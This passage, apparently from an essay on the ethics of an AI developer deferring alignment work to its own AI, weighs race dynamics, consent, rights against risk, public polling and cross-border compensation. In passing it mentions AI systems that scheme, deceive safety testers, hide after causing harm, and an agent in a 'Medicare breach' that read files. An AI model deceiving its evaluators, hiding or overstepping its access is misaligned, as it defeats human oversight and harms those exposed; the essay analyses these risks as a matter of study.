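In this notation, Tan assumes that d is zero. If one country waits, the other deploys an equally dangerous AI, so neither country's choice alone adds to the risk, even though the two countries together create all of it. The man whose bonfire endangers his neighbour's roof, by contrast, could remove the danger by putting out the fire.

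This calculation leaves out people in the rest of the world. Suppose each racing country has 5% of the world's population and everyone would lose equally. A planner acting for the whole world would count C twenty times and wait for a prize of about 2,233. This ordinary externality adds to the effect of the race, so even if the two countries agreed on the policy that was best for them, they would still impose far too much risk on everyone else.

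The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the winner takes everything. If the runner-up were guaranteed a quarter of the prize, the threshold for racing would double, and if it were guaranteed half, there would be no reason to race. Tan therefore suggests a treaty to share the winnings. With the numbers above, the runner-up would need about 48% of the prize for the countries to wait as long as the planner acting for both would.

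Tan mentions a more hopeful model from the RAND Corporation, in which Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. They model the decision whether to start a race, while Tan models a race already under way, in which each player assumes the other will keep racing.

### "Someone else would do it"

A developer accused of risking other people's lives can reply that a rival would take the same risk if it didn't. If this is true, the background risk is high, d is small, and people abroad have little reason to object to this particular decision. If the rival's AI is more dangerous, d could be negative, meaning that the deferral would make people abroad safer.

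This could be a good defence, but it has to establish quite a lot. Suppose deferral carries a 10% risk whoever does it. The added risk then depends on what the rival would do:

| Assumption | Background risk | Added risk (d) |
|---|---|---|
| The rival would certainly defer, and going first stops it | 10% | 0% |
| The rival would defer with 50% probability, and going first stops it | 5% | 5% |
| The rival would certainly defer, and going first doesn't stop it | 10% | 9% |
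| The rival would certainly defer, its AI carries a 15% risk, and going first stops it | 15% | −5% |

In the third row, the world faces two independent gambles with a combined risk of 19%. In the second row, d is more than twice the world's limit of 2%. To get below that limit, the actor would have to be more than 80% sure that the rival would otherwise defer.

The actor therefore needs evidence that the rival is able and likely to defer soon. It also needs to know that the rival isn't hurrying only because the actor is, since otherwise each could use the other's haste to justify its own. And it needs a believable account of how deferring first would stop the rival or contain the rival's AI. Redwood Research notes that there could be a substantial delay between a deferral and the first catastrophic danger from outside. A developer that expected such a delay could use some of that time to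 make its own deferral safer.

Claims that the rival is more dangerous deserve particular suspicion. In Tan's model, a country that thinks its own AI is more likely to be aligned than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, which he calls the "saviour premium". The premium equals the loss C multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities of alignment. If C is 1,000 and a country puts its own chance of success at 90% and its rival's at 80%, the premium is 100. That is ten times the cost of deployment, so the country would deploy an AI that was otherwise worthless. A worse catastrophe makes the premium bigger, so the people most worried about extinction could be the keenest to race. Tan thinks the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified their work in roughly this way. At most one of them can be right about having the safest AI, so anyone who uses this justification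 needs to support it with test results that an outsider has checked.

Tan argues that reliable checks on computing hardware, together with independent audits, could reassure a leader that its rival was far behind, leaving time for safety work. The same checks could also cause a last-minute sprint if they showed that someone was about to win.

The background risk also depends on what governments agree to. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the danger of losing control of AI as high if the US government races for dominance or leaves companies largely alone, medium if states hold one another back by threatening sabotage, and low under a coordinated international halt. The ratings are their own judgments, and they work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt. But it is hard to dispute that a deferral would add more risk if everyone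 else had stopped. An actor that has turned down a workable agreement is partly responsible for the background risk it cites in its defence.

### What a 90% chance of success leaves

Redwood Research tentatively puts the chance that deferral succeeds at ">90%?", assuming a good enough start, with no scheming, and a short lead over outside dangers. This estimate is a useful test case because it comes from someone fairly hopeful about deferral.

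If the chance of success were exactly 90%, the 10% chance of failure would be five times the world's limit in the worked example but well within the actor's limit. If failure killed everyone, this would mean 800 million expected deaths out of about 8 billion people. For a country with 5% of the world's population, 760 million of those deaths would be outside its borders.

The added risk may be lower than 10%. The estimate is for *more* than 90%, and some failures would presumably leave most people alive. The estimate also covers whether the AIs successfully handle dangers from outside the project, so part of the 10% is background risk that would exist without deferral.

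But the conditions might not hold. If the chance of a good enough start were 70%, and a bad start always led to failure, the overall chance of success would be 63%. The Redwood post predicts that a developer in a hurry would be unsure whether its AIs had reached any particular standard. The developer would defer to them once its best guess was that deferring was better than its alternatives, and the post warns that deferring at that point could eventually be "extremely risky" as time ran out. People in other countries might prefer an alternative that the developer had ruled out as too great a sacrifice, such as giving up its lead.

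### Benefits that cross borders

The world's limit of 2% follows from assuming that the loss would be 50 times the benefit. Someone who expected AI to cure most diseases would choose a very different ratio. An earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), examines how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth.

In his first model, AI makes everyone's consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. People should stop when a year of life becomes too valuable to gamble with. An average American values a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, and with these growth and risk figures the stopping point is ten times. How soon people reach it depends on a number called γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption stops making people better off:

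| γ | Years of AI-driven growth | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | about 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the annual risk were 2%, people should stop using the AI immediately in all three cases. Jones says he made up both risk figures to show how sensitive the answer is.

His second model has a single risk at the start. For 10% growth, the largest acceptable risk is 4.9% if γ is 2 and 1.9% if γ is 3. Even infinite consumption would raise these limits only to 7.1% and 2.6%, because the benefit of consumption is bounded. But if AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived to 200 on average, the limits would rise to 29% and 26.5%. A longer life directly offsets a risk of death, and its value doesn't level off as the value of consumption does. Someone who expected this could regard even the actor's 16% as too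 cautious.

In these models, a single planner chooses for everyone, and everyone shares equally in the growth. But Jones points out that people would disagree, because poorer people gain more from extra consumption and so should be more willing to accept risk. By his formula, with γ at 2 and an annual risk of 1%, someone living on half the average American's consumption should accept a total risk of about 11%, compared with 4% for the average American. At an annual risk of 2%, the American should stop immediately, while the poorer person should carry on for more than five years.

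This suggests that outsiders would not always vote for caution, provided the growth reaches them. At the 1% annual risk, the poorer person should refuse to gamble at all if AI raised their own consumption by less than 2.5% a year, a quarter of the growth that Jones assumes. If the growth mostly stayed in the country that deferred, people in poor countries would bear the risk for very little benefit.

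Sharing the benefit would therefore bring the two sides' risk limits closer together. If the actor's share in the worked example fell from 40% to 10%, its limit would drop from 16% to 4%, and the outsiders' limit would rise from 1.3% to 1.9%. At a share of 5%, both would accept a risk of up to 2%. The outsiders would need to be confident of receiving their part, since a promise the actor could later withdraw would be of little use to them.

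Jones mentions two reasons the acceptable risk could be lower. Waiting might be better if safety work could reduce the danger. His planner also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, while many people would think it much worse.

### Well-meaning actors who misjudge the risk

An actor that counted every loss in full could still defer when it shouldn't, simply by making a mistake. The more actors there are, the more likely it is that one of them will do so. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse situations in which any member of a group can go ahead alone and affect everyone. If each has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful project to be good, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one of N actors goes ahead is

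1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging that it is safe to defer to their AI on alignment. The chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. This could happen even if none of them were greedy or unusually careless, because the decision would fall to whichever developer was most optimistic. Making developers pay for the harm they caused wouldn't fix this, because a developer that sincerely believed its AI was safe wouldn't expect to pay.

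The developers' errors might well be correlated, because they use similar training methods and tests and may rely on similar AI models to interpret the results. If all five were always right or wrong together, the chance that at least one deferred wrongly would fall to 10%. If they shared a single judgment half the time and judged independently the other half, it would be about 26%.

Correlation also makes it less useful for the developers to consult one another. If their errors were independent, a majority vote among the five would wrongly approve deferral less than 1% of the time, but if their errors were perfectly correlated, it would do so 10% of the time, as often as a single developer. If commercial pressure raised every developer's chance of error to 30%, there would be an 83% chance that at least one of five independent developers wrongly went ahead.

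Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Actors could share their evidence and reasoning before anyone moves, although they often still disagree afterwards. An actor could also reason that if it is the only one in favour, it has probably overestimated the benefits, much as a sensible bidder at an auction allows for the chance that the highest bid is too high. Or actors could accept the decision of a group or institution even when they disagree with it. National law may not be enough for this, because the country with the highest opinion of a project is the most likely to permit it.

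The good that people have often done by acting alone seems a weak reason to tolerate unilateral deferral, where a single failure could be irreversible. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most of the people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that such successes may be more memorable than failures, and that in the past the curse may have usefully offset people's excessive deference to authority.

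Vetoes create the same problem in reverse. If 20 states could each block a safe deferral, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly doing so, the chance that at least one blocked it would be 88%. A majority vote avoids both problems when errors are reasonably independent, but somebody has to decide who votes. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a vote among those able to carry out the project, without committing to it. They admit this could skew the result, because some who thought the project was a bad idea may never have developed the means to carry it out. A country that had decided against building advanced AI because of the danger would then have no vote on whether others should trust theirs. Bostrom and colleagues also raise the possibility of a vote by everyone affected, and leave the question open.

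## Whether exposing people to this risk without their consent wrongs them

A gamble can be good for the people exposed to it and still wrong them, if whoever took it could have asked them first and didn't. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) begins with a taxi driver who reaches a canal just as the bridge starts to lift. The driver asks his passengers, a family of three, whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so any sane passenger would say no.

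Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was then about to release OpenAI's GPT-5, and points to three differences. The passengers know the size of the risk, while nobody has a reliable estimate for a new AI. The taxi ride puts four lives at stake, and the AI puts eight billion. The driver also asks the passengers for their consent, while Altman doesn't ask the people he would put at risk. Häggström thinks all three differences make Altman's duty to hold back even stronger than the driver's. The number of lives may not, because an AI could also do vastly more good than saving five minutes, and a cost-benefit calculation weighs the good against the harm. But the lack of consent remains even if the benefits are enormous.

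### Faust parameters and repeated risks

Some risks are too small for anyone to object to. Häggström would let a driver attempt a manoeuvre with a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of a fatal crash. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of human extinction that a person would accept in return for continued AI development. He puts his own at 2%, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström doesn't give his own figure, but says it is far below the current risk, which he thinks is at least 10%. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, although he hesitates to rely on multiplying a tiny probability by a huge loss.

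He also warns against applying a Faust parameter to each new AI separately. If each release carried an independent 2% risk of human extinction, the cumulative risk would pass 50% after 35 releases. Deferral has the same problem, since each AI would judge its successor. Someone willing to accept 2% in total could allow only about 0.2% for each of ten generations.

People differ in their Faust parameter, the highest risk of catastrophe they would accept in exchange for AI's benefits, and an AI catastrophe would also harm those whose parameter is low. Aaronson can accept a 2% risk for himself, but that doesn't obviously entitle anyone to impose it on a person who would accept only 0.01%.

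### Asking eight billion people

Doctors need a patient's informed consent before they operate. Häggström doubts that this rule can govern large engineering projects. If everyone had a veto, hardly any project that affected many people could go ahead, and the technological progress that has made the world richer would stop. Without one, some people would bear a risk they hadn't agreed to. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Häggström cites, thinks this should not be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

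Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He thinks people have a claim to this even if AI never kills anyone, because success would also transform their jobs and societies. But people in Nairobi couldn't consent through an American election. In a later essay, *Full speed ahead!*, he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

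Approval by vote is very different from a patient's consent, since people who voted against the risk would still bear it. A vote might still make the decision legitimate, as it can make a tax legitimate for those who voted against it. The complaint against a developer or state that defers to its own AI would then be that it had no authority to decide for everyone, which is easier to defend than the claim that it needed each person's agreement.

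Consent also has to be informed, which would be difficult if a developer or state deferred to its own AI on alignment. Outsiders would need to know the size of the risk, but much of the evidence would come from the AI whose reliability was in question. Häggström similarly objects that safety tests can be trusted only if the model can't or won't deceive the people running them, which is part of what the tests are supposed to establish.

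### Prohibiting a risk or paying for it

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, treats a person's rights as a boundary that others may not cross without permission. He sees three ways to deal with an act that only might cross it:

1. Prohibit the act, and punish anyone who does it even if no harm results.
2. Allow it if the actor compensates the people it actually harms.
3. Allow it if the actor compensates everyone it puts at risk.

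Compensating only the people harmed is by far the easiest policy to administer, but Nozick gives several reasons not to allow every act on those terms. The first is that such acts can frighten people they never injure. A man might think someone who received $2,000 for a broken arm was lucky, but if a stranger told him, "I may break your arm next month, and I'll pay you $2,000 if I do", he would spend the month afraid. The stranger might pay the people he injured, but nobody would compensate the others for their fear. Compensation that only just covers the loss also leaves the whole gain with the person who acted without consent, when the victim might have negotiated a share of it. Some injuries may be impossible to compensate, and compensation for others may cost more than the actor owns.

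All of these reasons apply to deferral. If everyone died, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation, so a developer could only compensate people in advance, for the risk itself. Without such compensation, the only option left on Nozick's list is to prohibit deferral.

Nozick allows some acts without prior consent when consent is impossible or very hard to obtain, for instance because nobody can tell in advance who the victim will be. This exception covers only obstacles "other than the victim's refusing to agree", and it doesn't extend to acts that people fear. A developer might claim the exception because it can't negotiate with eight billion people, but it or its government could ask other governments, which would be far easier than asking every person, and find out whether they refuse.

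Nozick admits he can't say how large a risk must be before it violates someone's rights. A limit based on expected harm would have to be very low, because his tradition counts even the theft of a penny as a violation. At the $10 million that US agencies put on a life, a one-in-a-billion chance of death is an expected loss of one cent, so a limit that low would prohibit most of what people do.

### Whether there is a right against risk

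McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, thinks the solution is to accept that rights can sometimes be overridden. Suppose a man will die without a drug, and his neighbour, who is away on holiday, has plenty of it. He may take what he needs, but he owes her compensation because the drug belongs to her. He may not take it merely for pleasure, or if she needs it to stay alive.

McCarthy argues that people have a right not to have others impose risks of harm on them, but that this right can be overridden if the act does enough good. The greater the expected harm, the more good the act must do. A pleasant outing is enough to justify the small risk of an ordinary drive, and getting a critically injured person to hospital may justify the greater risk of speeding. In normal circumstances, no amount of good would justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation.

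On this view, a deferral infringes the right of everyone it endangers but may still be permissible. A deferral with a 1% chance of killing everyone would burden each person 10,000 times as much as a drive with a one-in-a-million chance of killing them. McCarthy suggests that, for the infringement to be permissible, at least one person may also have to gain more than the right-holder loses. That condition would be easy to meet if AI cured fatal diseases, since a dying child would gain far more than a healthy adult would lose from a 1% risk of death. McCarthy leaves open how far the good must outweigh the harm.

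McCarthy also considers a case that seems to count against his view. Most people would forgive a man for taking a Sunday drive that carries a one-in-a-million risk of killing his neighbour Jones. They wouldn't forgive him for playing Russian roulette on Jones with one bullet in a million chambers, even if he enjoyed it just as much as the drive. McCarthy suspects they are responding to the man's intentions, which a theory of rights could take into account. A developer that deferred to its own AI on alignment would presumably resemble the driver in not intending anyone's death.

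Judith Jarvis Thomson, on whose work McCarthy builds, denied that people have a right against risk. In "Imposing Risks", she imagines turning on her stove and accidentally causing her neighbour's death. She holds that turning on the stove was permissible, though she ought not to have caused the death. If people have a right only against the harm itself, a deferral infringes nobody's right if it succeeds, and if it kills everyone, nobody is left to complain. The deferral might still be wrong for some other reason, because Thomson, as McCarthy reads her, doesn't expect a theory of rights to explain everything about risk. But her view gives little support to outsiders, who need to make their complaint before the deferral happens.

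Thomson also puts a lot of weight on actual outcomes. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, the philosopher John Oberdiek argues that we should judge a risk by the evidence available at the time, and that people have a duty to take reasonable care in looking for evidence before they act.

A developer that defers to its AI agents might sincerely believe that its next AI is almost certainly not scheming, because the agents have counted dependent studies as independent. By Oberdiek's standard, the developer would still have done wrong if a reasonable developer would have had someone independent check the work. The standard excuses a developer that made every reasonable check and was still mistaken.

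Häggström describes two cases in which people went ahead despite calls for more research. Before the first nuclear explosion in 1945, three physicists studied whether it could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They concluded that this was very unlikely, but that further work was "highly desirable". When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it wrote in the technical report that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating autonomously and gathering resources, and that fully understanding the risks would take more research. Nothing terrible happened either time, and physicists now know that the atmosphere couldn't have caught fire. But on Oberdiek's view, a harmless outcome doesn't settle whether the people in charge had investigated the risk enough.

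These theories disagree, and none is complete. Steigleder observes in *Risk and Rights* that philosophers working on the problem have so far produced only sketches.

### The paralysis problem

If exposing people to any risk without their consent is wrong, then driving is wrong, since drivers don't ask pedestrians for permission. Cooking is wrong too, because a kitchen fire can spread to the house next door. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. A principle that forbids ordinary activities like these can't show that deferral is wrong, so any objection to deferral has to explain why driving is acceptable.

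McCarthy answers that driving does enough good to outweigh the small burden it puts on each person. Nozick discusses another answer, from the legal philosopher Charles Fried, who holds that people would agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death because each gains the freedom to pursue their own ends in exchange. Nozick thinks this is somewhat unfair, for example to a child who dies in an accident before enjoying the freedom that adults receive in return for the risk.

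In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Hansson argues that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Road traffic can meet this test where even people who don't drive benefit from ambulances, buses and deliveries to shops, and where the rules on speed, licences and insurance apply to everyone.

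Deferral seems different from driving in at least four ways, but some of these differences are weaker than they look.

The World Health Organization estimates that road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, or roughly 1 in 6,700 of the world's population. Over a 70-year life, that is a risk of about 1%. If a single decision to defer to an AI on alignment had a 1% chance of killing everyone, it would be about as dangerous to each person as a lifetime of traffic. People do tolerate risks of that size, though they get 70 years of transport in return. A 10% chance would be equivalent to ten lifetimes of traffic.

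After a car crash, the survivors can sue the driver, lower the speed limit or redesign the road. People can learn from over a million road deaths a year because nearly everyone survives. Nobody could learn from an extinction, and even a lesser loss of control over AI might leave people unable to act on what they had learned. I think this difference is a decisive reason not to treat a large risk of extinction as just a great many car crashes, but it matters much less for a bounded accident such as the Medicare breach.

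**Lack of reciprocity.** A driver who endangers other people is usually also endangered by them. A farmer in Kenya has no powerful AI with which to endanger people in California, so she gains nothing from Fried's exchange of risks. On Hansson's view, she might still have reason to accept the risk if she received enough of the benefits as part of a fair system, but a foreign company's private decision is hardly such a system.

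People can't avoid the risk from a misaligned AI by moving away, as someone afraid of traffic can by moving to a quiet village. The same is true of climate change and of pandemics that start abroad, yet few would conclude that every flight or farm that adds to these risks wrongs the whole world. Because people can't opt out, it is more important that they have some other protection, such as a fair share of the benefits or some control over the decision.

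Even together, these differences don't make every deferral wrong. A deferral that added a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe would be easier to excuse than driving. But the usual excuses for driving don't apply to a deferral that carries a risk of several percent, can't be undone and mostly benefits people other than those it endangers.

### When deferral makes outsiders safer

The theories disagree most sharply about a deferral that reduces the total risk. Suppose people in other countries face a 15% risk from a rival's AI, and a developer could reduce this to 10% by deferring first. On McCarthy's view, they would have little to complain about, because the developer would have lowered their risk. The deferral might also pass Hansson's test if the developer's system were fair to them in other ways.

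In *Dominating Risk Impositions* (2022), Kritika Maheshwari and Sven Nyholm draw on a tradition in political philosophy that defines freedom as not being subject to another's unchecked power. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could choose to stop being kind at any time. Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that imposing a risk can be wrong in a similar way if it puts people at the mercy of someone who can decide their fate without answering to them.

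A developer that made people abroad safer this year could make them less safe next year, and they couldn't stop it. Full deferral might add a further form of domination, since people abroad would then depend on an AI that even its developer no longer controlled. This suggests accountability as the remedy, so money alone wouldn't remove the objection. The objection also has the advantage of allowing ordinary driving, because drivers answer to traffic laws and courts.

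But domination is common. A central bank in a large economy, for example, can cause a recession abroad without answering to foreigners. If this wrongs them at all, a good enough reason can presumably outweigh the wrong. It would be strange to refuse a cut in the risk of extinction from 15% to 10% because the people able to make it did not answer to everyone affected. It is more sensible to conclude that they may act in an emergency but then owe other countries an explanation and some control over what follows.

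### Whether people would agree if someone asked

A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient who would want the operation. A developer or state that defers to its own AI on alignment might similarly argue that people would accept the risk if they understood what they could gain. Nick Bostrom, who did much to make extinction from AI a serious academic subject, makes the best case for this argument.

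Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers an AI far more capable than people. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and prefers one with risky surgery for an illness that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die eventually. If a superintelligent AI could cure disease and reverse ageing, people might die only as often as healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries do now, which would give them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If x is the risk that the AI immediately kills everyone, launching it raises average life expectancy whenever

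(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. Bostrom also considers an AI that adds only 20 years, in which case the limit falls to 33%. The same calculation gives different limits to people of different ages:

| Years left without AI | Limit if success brings 1,400 years | Limit if success adds 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 67% |
| 40 | 97% | 33% |
| 60 | 96% | 25% |

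These are the levels of risk at which a launch stops increasing life expectancy. Bostrom doesn't recommend them, and he writes that his paper doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

They also compare launching now with never launching, when people could wait for the AI to become safer. In Bostrom's simplest model of waiting, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

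where m₀ is the current annual death rate (1 in 40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400) and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by a fifth each year, r is about 0.22 and the launch should wait until the risk is about 10%. That would take a little over three years from a starting risk of 20%, and just over seven from 50%. For the threshold to be as low as Aaronson's 2%, the risk would have to be falling by about 70% a year.

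Even a patient who cared only about living longer would often refuse to be rushed. In Bostrom's more elaborate models, the best course tends to be moving quickly until a powerful AI is ready, then pausing for months or a few years before using it fully. A company that skipped the pause to beat a rival couldn't use his paper to claim hypothetical consent.

Life expectancy is also a poor guide to what people would accept. Bostrom notes that few would take a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once, although it would leave their life expectancy unchanged. When he accounts for this by treating extra years as less valuable the longer a life gets, he finds that it is better to wait somewhat longer before launch. His main analysis leaves out future generations, and he acknowledges that a grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake.

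Like Jones, Bostrom thinks poorer people have more reason to accept the risk. He adds that the old and the sick should generally want an earlier launch, because they have less time to wait. But he doesn't examine whether citizens of the leading country would gain more than everyone else.

Even if Bostrom is right about people's interests, the comparison with surgery is flawed because people abroad, unlike an unconscious patient, can be asked for their consent. A surgeon may not operate on a conscious patient who refuses, even if the operation would raise the patient's life expectancy. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent, which he finds "shockingly elitist". He thinks that most people, if asked, would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. This is only his guess, but the possibility that people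 would refuse is a reason to ask them.

Nozick also argues that it is difficult to work out accurately what someone would have charged for permission, and that the best way to find out is to negotiate with them. A developer would also be tempted to overestimate how much risk other people would accept, and might be a bad judge of ordinary values. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a polemic against utilitarians in the industry, cites a guess by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior. The true figure may be much lower, but developers can't treat their own willingness to run the risk as evidence that everyone else is willing.

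### What people say when asked

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and until the project also has "strong public buy-in". The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry and Meghan (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). More than 15,000 people had signed by the end of the first day.

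The Statement treats safety and public support as separate conditions, so even a superintelligence that scientists agreed was safe would need the public's approval. This is close to Häggström's demand for collective consent. But the Statement doesn't define "strong public buy-in" or specify which countries' publics must give it. In *The perpetual technological cage*, a signatory wants a global consensus, because without one "the risks will be shared by all, but the upside won't".

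Surveys are better evidence of public opinion than petitions, whose signers are self-selected. In a US poll quoted in the discussion under plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), 64% of respondents felt that superhuman AI shouldn't be developed until it is proven safe, or shouldn't be developed at all. Only 5% supported the current path of fast, unregulated development. The 5% figure is more informative, because the 64% combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would be satisfied by good evidence of safety. However, "fast, unregulated" isn't a neutral description.

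Other surveys cover AI in general. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* cites a 2026 Pew Research Center study in which half of American adults said the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and 10% said it made them more excited than concerned. The article concludes that the public, if given a vote, would probably end the effort to build ever more powerful AI. That goes well beyond the evidence, since someone can worry about AI in daily life and still want more powerful AI to help cure cancer.

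Opinion outside the United States seems to be more mixed. In 2025 Pew put a similar question to adults in 25 countries. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. The share who were more concerned than excited was 16% in South Korea and 50% in the United States. If these attitudes carry over to larger risks, some people in other countries might be more willing than Americans to let development continue.

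These poll answers may not carry over to deferral. None of the questions mentions a probability of extinction, a longer life or a foreign company that lets its AI judge the next one. A survey on deferral would have to include all three and repeat the question with different numbers, because answers about unfamiliar risks can depend heavily on the wording. For now, the polls show that a developer can't presume the public agrees, but they don't show that most people in the world would refuse whatever the terms.

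In 2016, according to Truthdig, Sam Altman told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board. He said that if he weren't involved, he would want to know why other people got to decide what happened to him. OpenAI never held such an election, according to Truthdig.

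## Why compensation is hard to pay for a failed deferral

A developer that can't get everyone's consent might promise to pay for any harm it causes. Whether it could pay would depend on how badly the deferral failed. In a contained incident, such as the Medicare breach, the victims are easy to identify and the developer can afford to pay them. A larger catastrophe, such as the collapse of hospitals and power grids in several countries, would leave most people alive but cost far more than the developer owns. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to pay or be paid.

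### How a company's assets limit its liability

A court can't collect more from a company than the company has. If a company with assets A has a probability p of causing a loss L, its expected liability is at most

p × min(L, A).

Suppose a company has $500 billion in assets and is legally liable for all the harm it causes. With some illustrative probabilities and losses, its position would be:

| | Contained incident | Ruinous catastrophe | Extinction |
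|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | $10 million | $10 trillion | 8 billion lives |
| Probability | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Expected loss | $1 million | $100 billion | 80 million lives |
| Company's expected liability | $1 million | $5 billion | nothing |

A safety measure that halved the risk of the ruinous catastrophe would save the world $50 billion in expected losses but save the company only $2.5 billion. A company that cared only about its liability therefore wouldn't spend $10 billion on the measure. It would make the same choice if the catastrophe were ten times worse, because it can't lose more than its assets.

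Liability could still do a lot to discourage a reckless deferral, because the company also gets only part of the benefit. The company in the earlier model got 5% of the benefit and bore 0.1% of the loss, so it would accept any risk. If it also stood to lose $500 billion, it would bear about 5% of a $10 trillion loss and would accept a risk of up to about 2%, which is also the most the world should accept. But if the loss and the benefit were both ten times larger and the liability were still $500 billion, the company would bear only about 0.6% of the loss and would accept a risk of up to about 17%.

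### The 2006 principles on cross-border harm

The most general model for compensation is the International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006), the work of a UN body of legal experts. The principles cover hazardous activities that are lawful but might cause significant harm in another country, including activities with a low probability of disaster. A state that allows such an activity should ensure "prompt and adequate compensation" for victims abroad. To do this, it should:

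- make the operator liable without requiring victims to prove fault
- require the operator to hold insurance, bonds or other financial security
- set up an industry-wide fund where appropriate
- make sure more money is available if all this falls short

The commission thinks it would be unjust to make victims prove negligence when the technology is complex and the industry keeps its risks secret. It thinks the case for liability without fault is even stronger when the defendant introduced the risk unilaterally. Both points apply well to deferral, since someone in Jakarta could hardly show which decision inside an AI company was careless. Even under liability without fault, victims would have to prove that the company's AI caused the damage.

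The principles define the operator as whoever is "in command or control" of the activity when the accident happens. A developer that had fully deferred might argue that it no longer controlled its AI. One answer is in the commission's explanation, which says liability should fall on whoever has the most effective control of the risk or is able to pay.

For a contained incident, the *2006 Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* (unofficial full text, Centre for International Law) would work best where an AI did physical damage, for example by disabling a hospital's equipment. They cover harm that arises through an activity's "physical consequences", so they probably wouldn't cover the Medicare breach, in which an agent read some files. Under the principles, the state of origin has a duty to notify affected countries promptly, and foreign victims should have remedies there as good as those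 of local victims.

Even so, compensation can be slow and incomplete. The commission regards a payment as adequate even if it doesn't cover all the damage, provided it isn't arbitrary or grossly disproportionate to the damage. The litigation over the Amoco Cadiz, a tanker that spilled its oil off Brittany in 1978, took 13 years. The court awarded about $45 million for the costs of the spill and $39 million in interest, but nothing for the ecological damage.

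After a ruinous catastrophe, the victims would depend on the state's duty to find more money. But the principles aren't binding, and the state doesn't necessarily have to pay anything itself. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, recalls that an earlier proposal to make states strictly liable met resistance because the activities were lawful. Developing countries also worried about answering for multinationals whose risks they couldn't assess. They had in mind the gas disaster in Bhopal, India, at a plant that a US company controlled. With deferral, the positions would probably be reversed, and many of these countries would have reason to want the home state to pay.

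### Cosmos 954 and liability between states

A state can usually pay more than a company. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a state that launches a satellite is liable for any damage it causes on the ground in another country, whether or not the state was careless, and there is no upper limit. But according to the International Law Commission, states have accepted this kind of liability essentially only for outer space.

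In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite, broke up over Canada's Northwest Territories. Cohen (1981), in *Canada settles with Russia for satellite crash*, reported that after three rounds of talks the Soviet Union had agreed to pay less than half of what Canada claimed. The agreement, in UNOOSA's *Disintegration of COSMOS 954 over Canadian territory in 1978* (1981), set the sum at C$3 million "in full and final settlement". The discount doesn't show that the convention failed, because governments settle for less than they claim for many reasons. Canada got an agreement from a hostile superpower just over three years after the crash, without suing in a Soviet court.

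That makes the space convention the most promising of these models for a contained incident. But everyone knew who owned the satellite, whereas Australia learned about the Medicare breach from OpenAI's own email. An AI that tried to hide would be harder to trace. The convention also covers only space objects, so extending the idea to AI would require a new treaty that the states most likely to defer would have to sign.

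In a ruinous catastrophe, a rich state could pay far more than a company. The United States could in principle pay $10 trillion, about a third of its annual output, over several decades. Forcing it to pay would be harder. Even under the space convention, a claims commission's award is binding only if both states have agreed that it will be.

### Nuclear treaties and their caps

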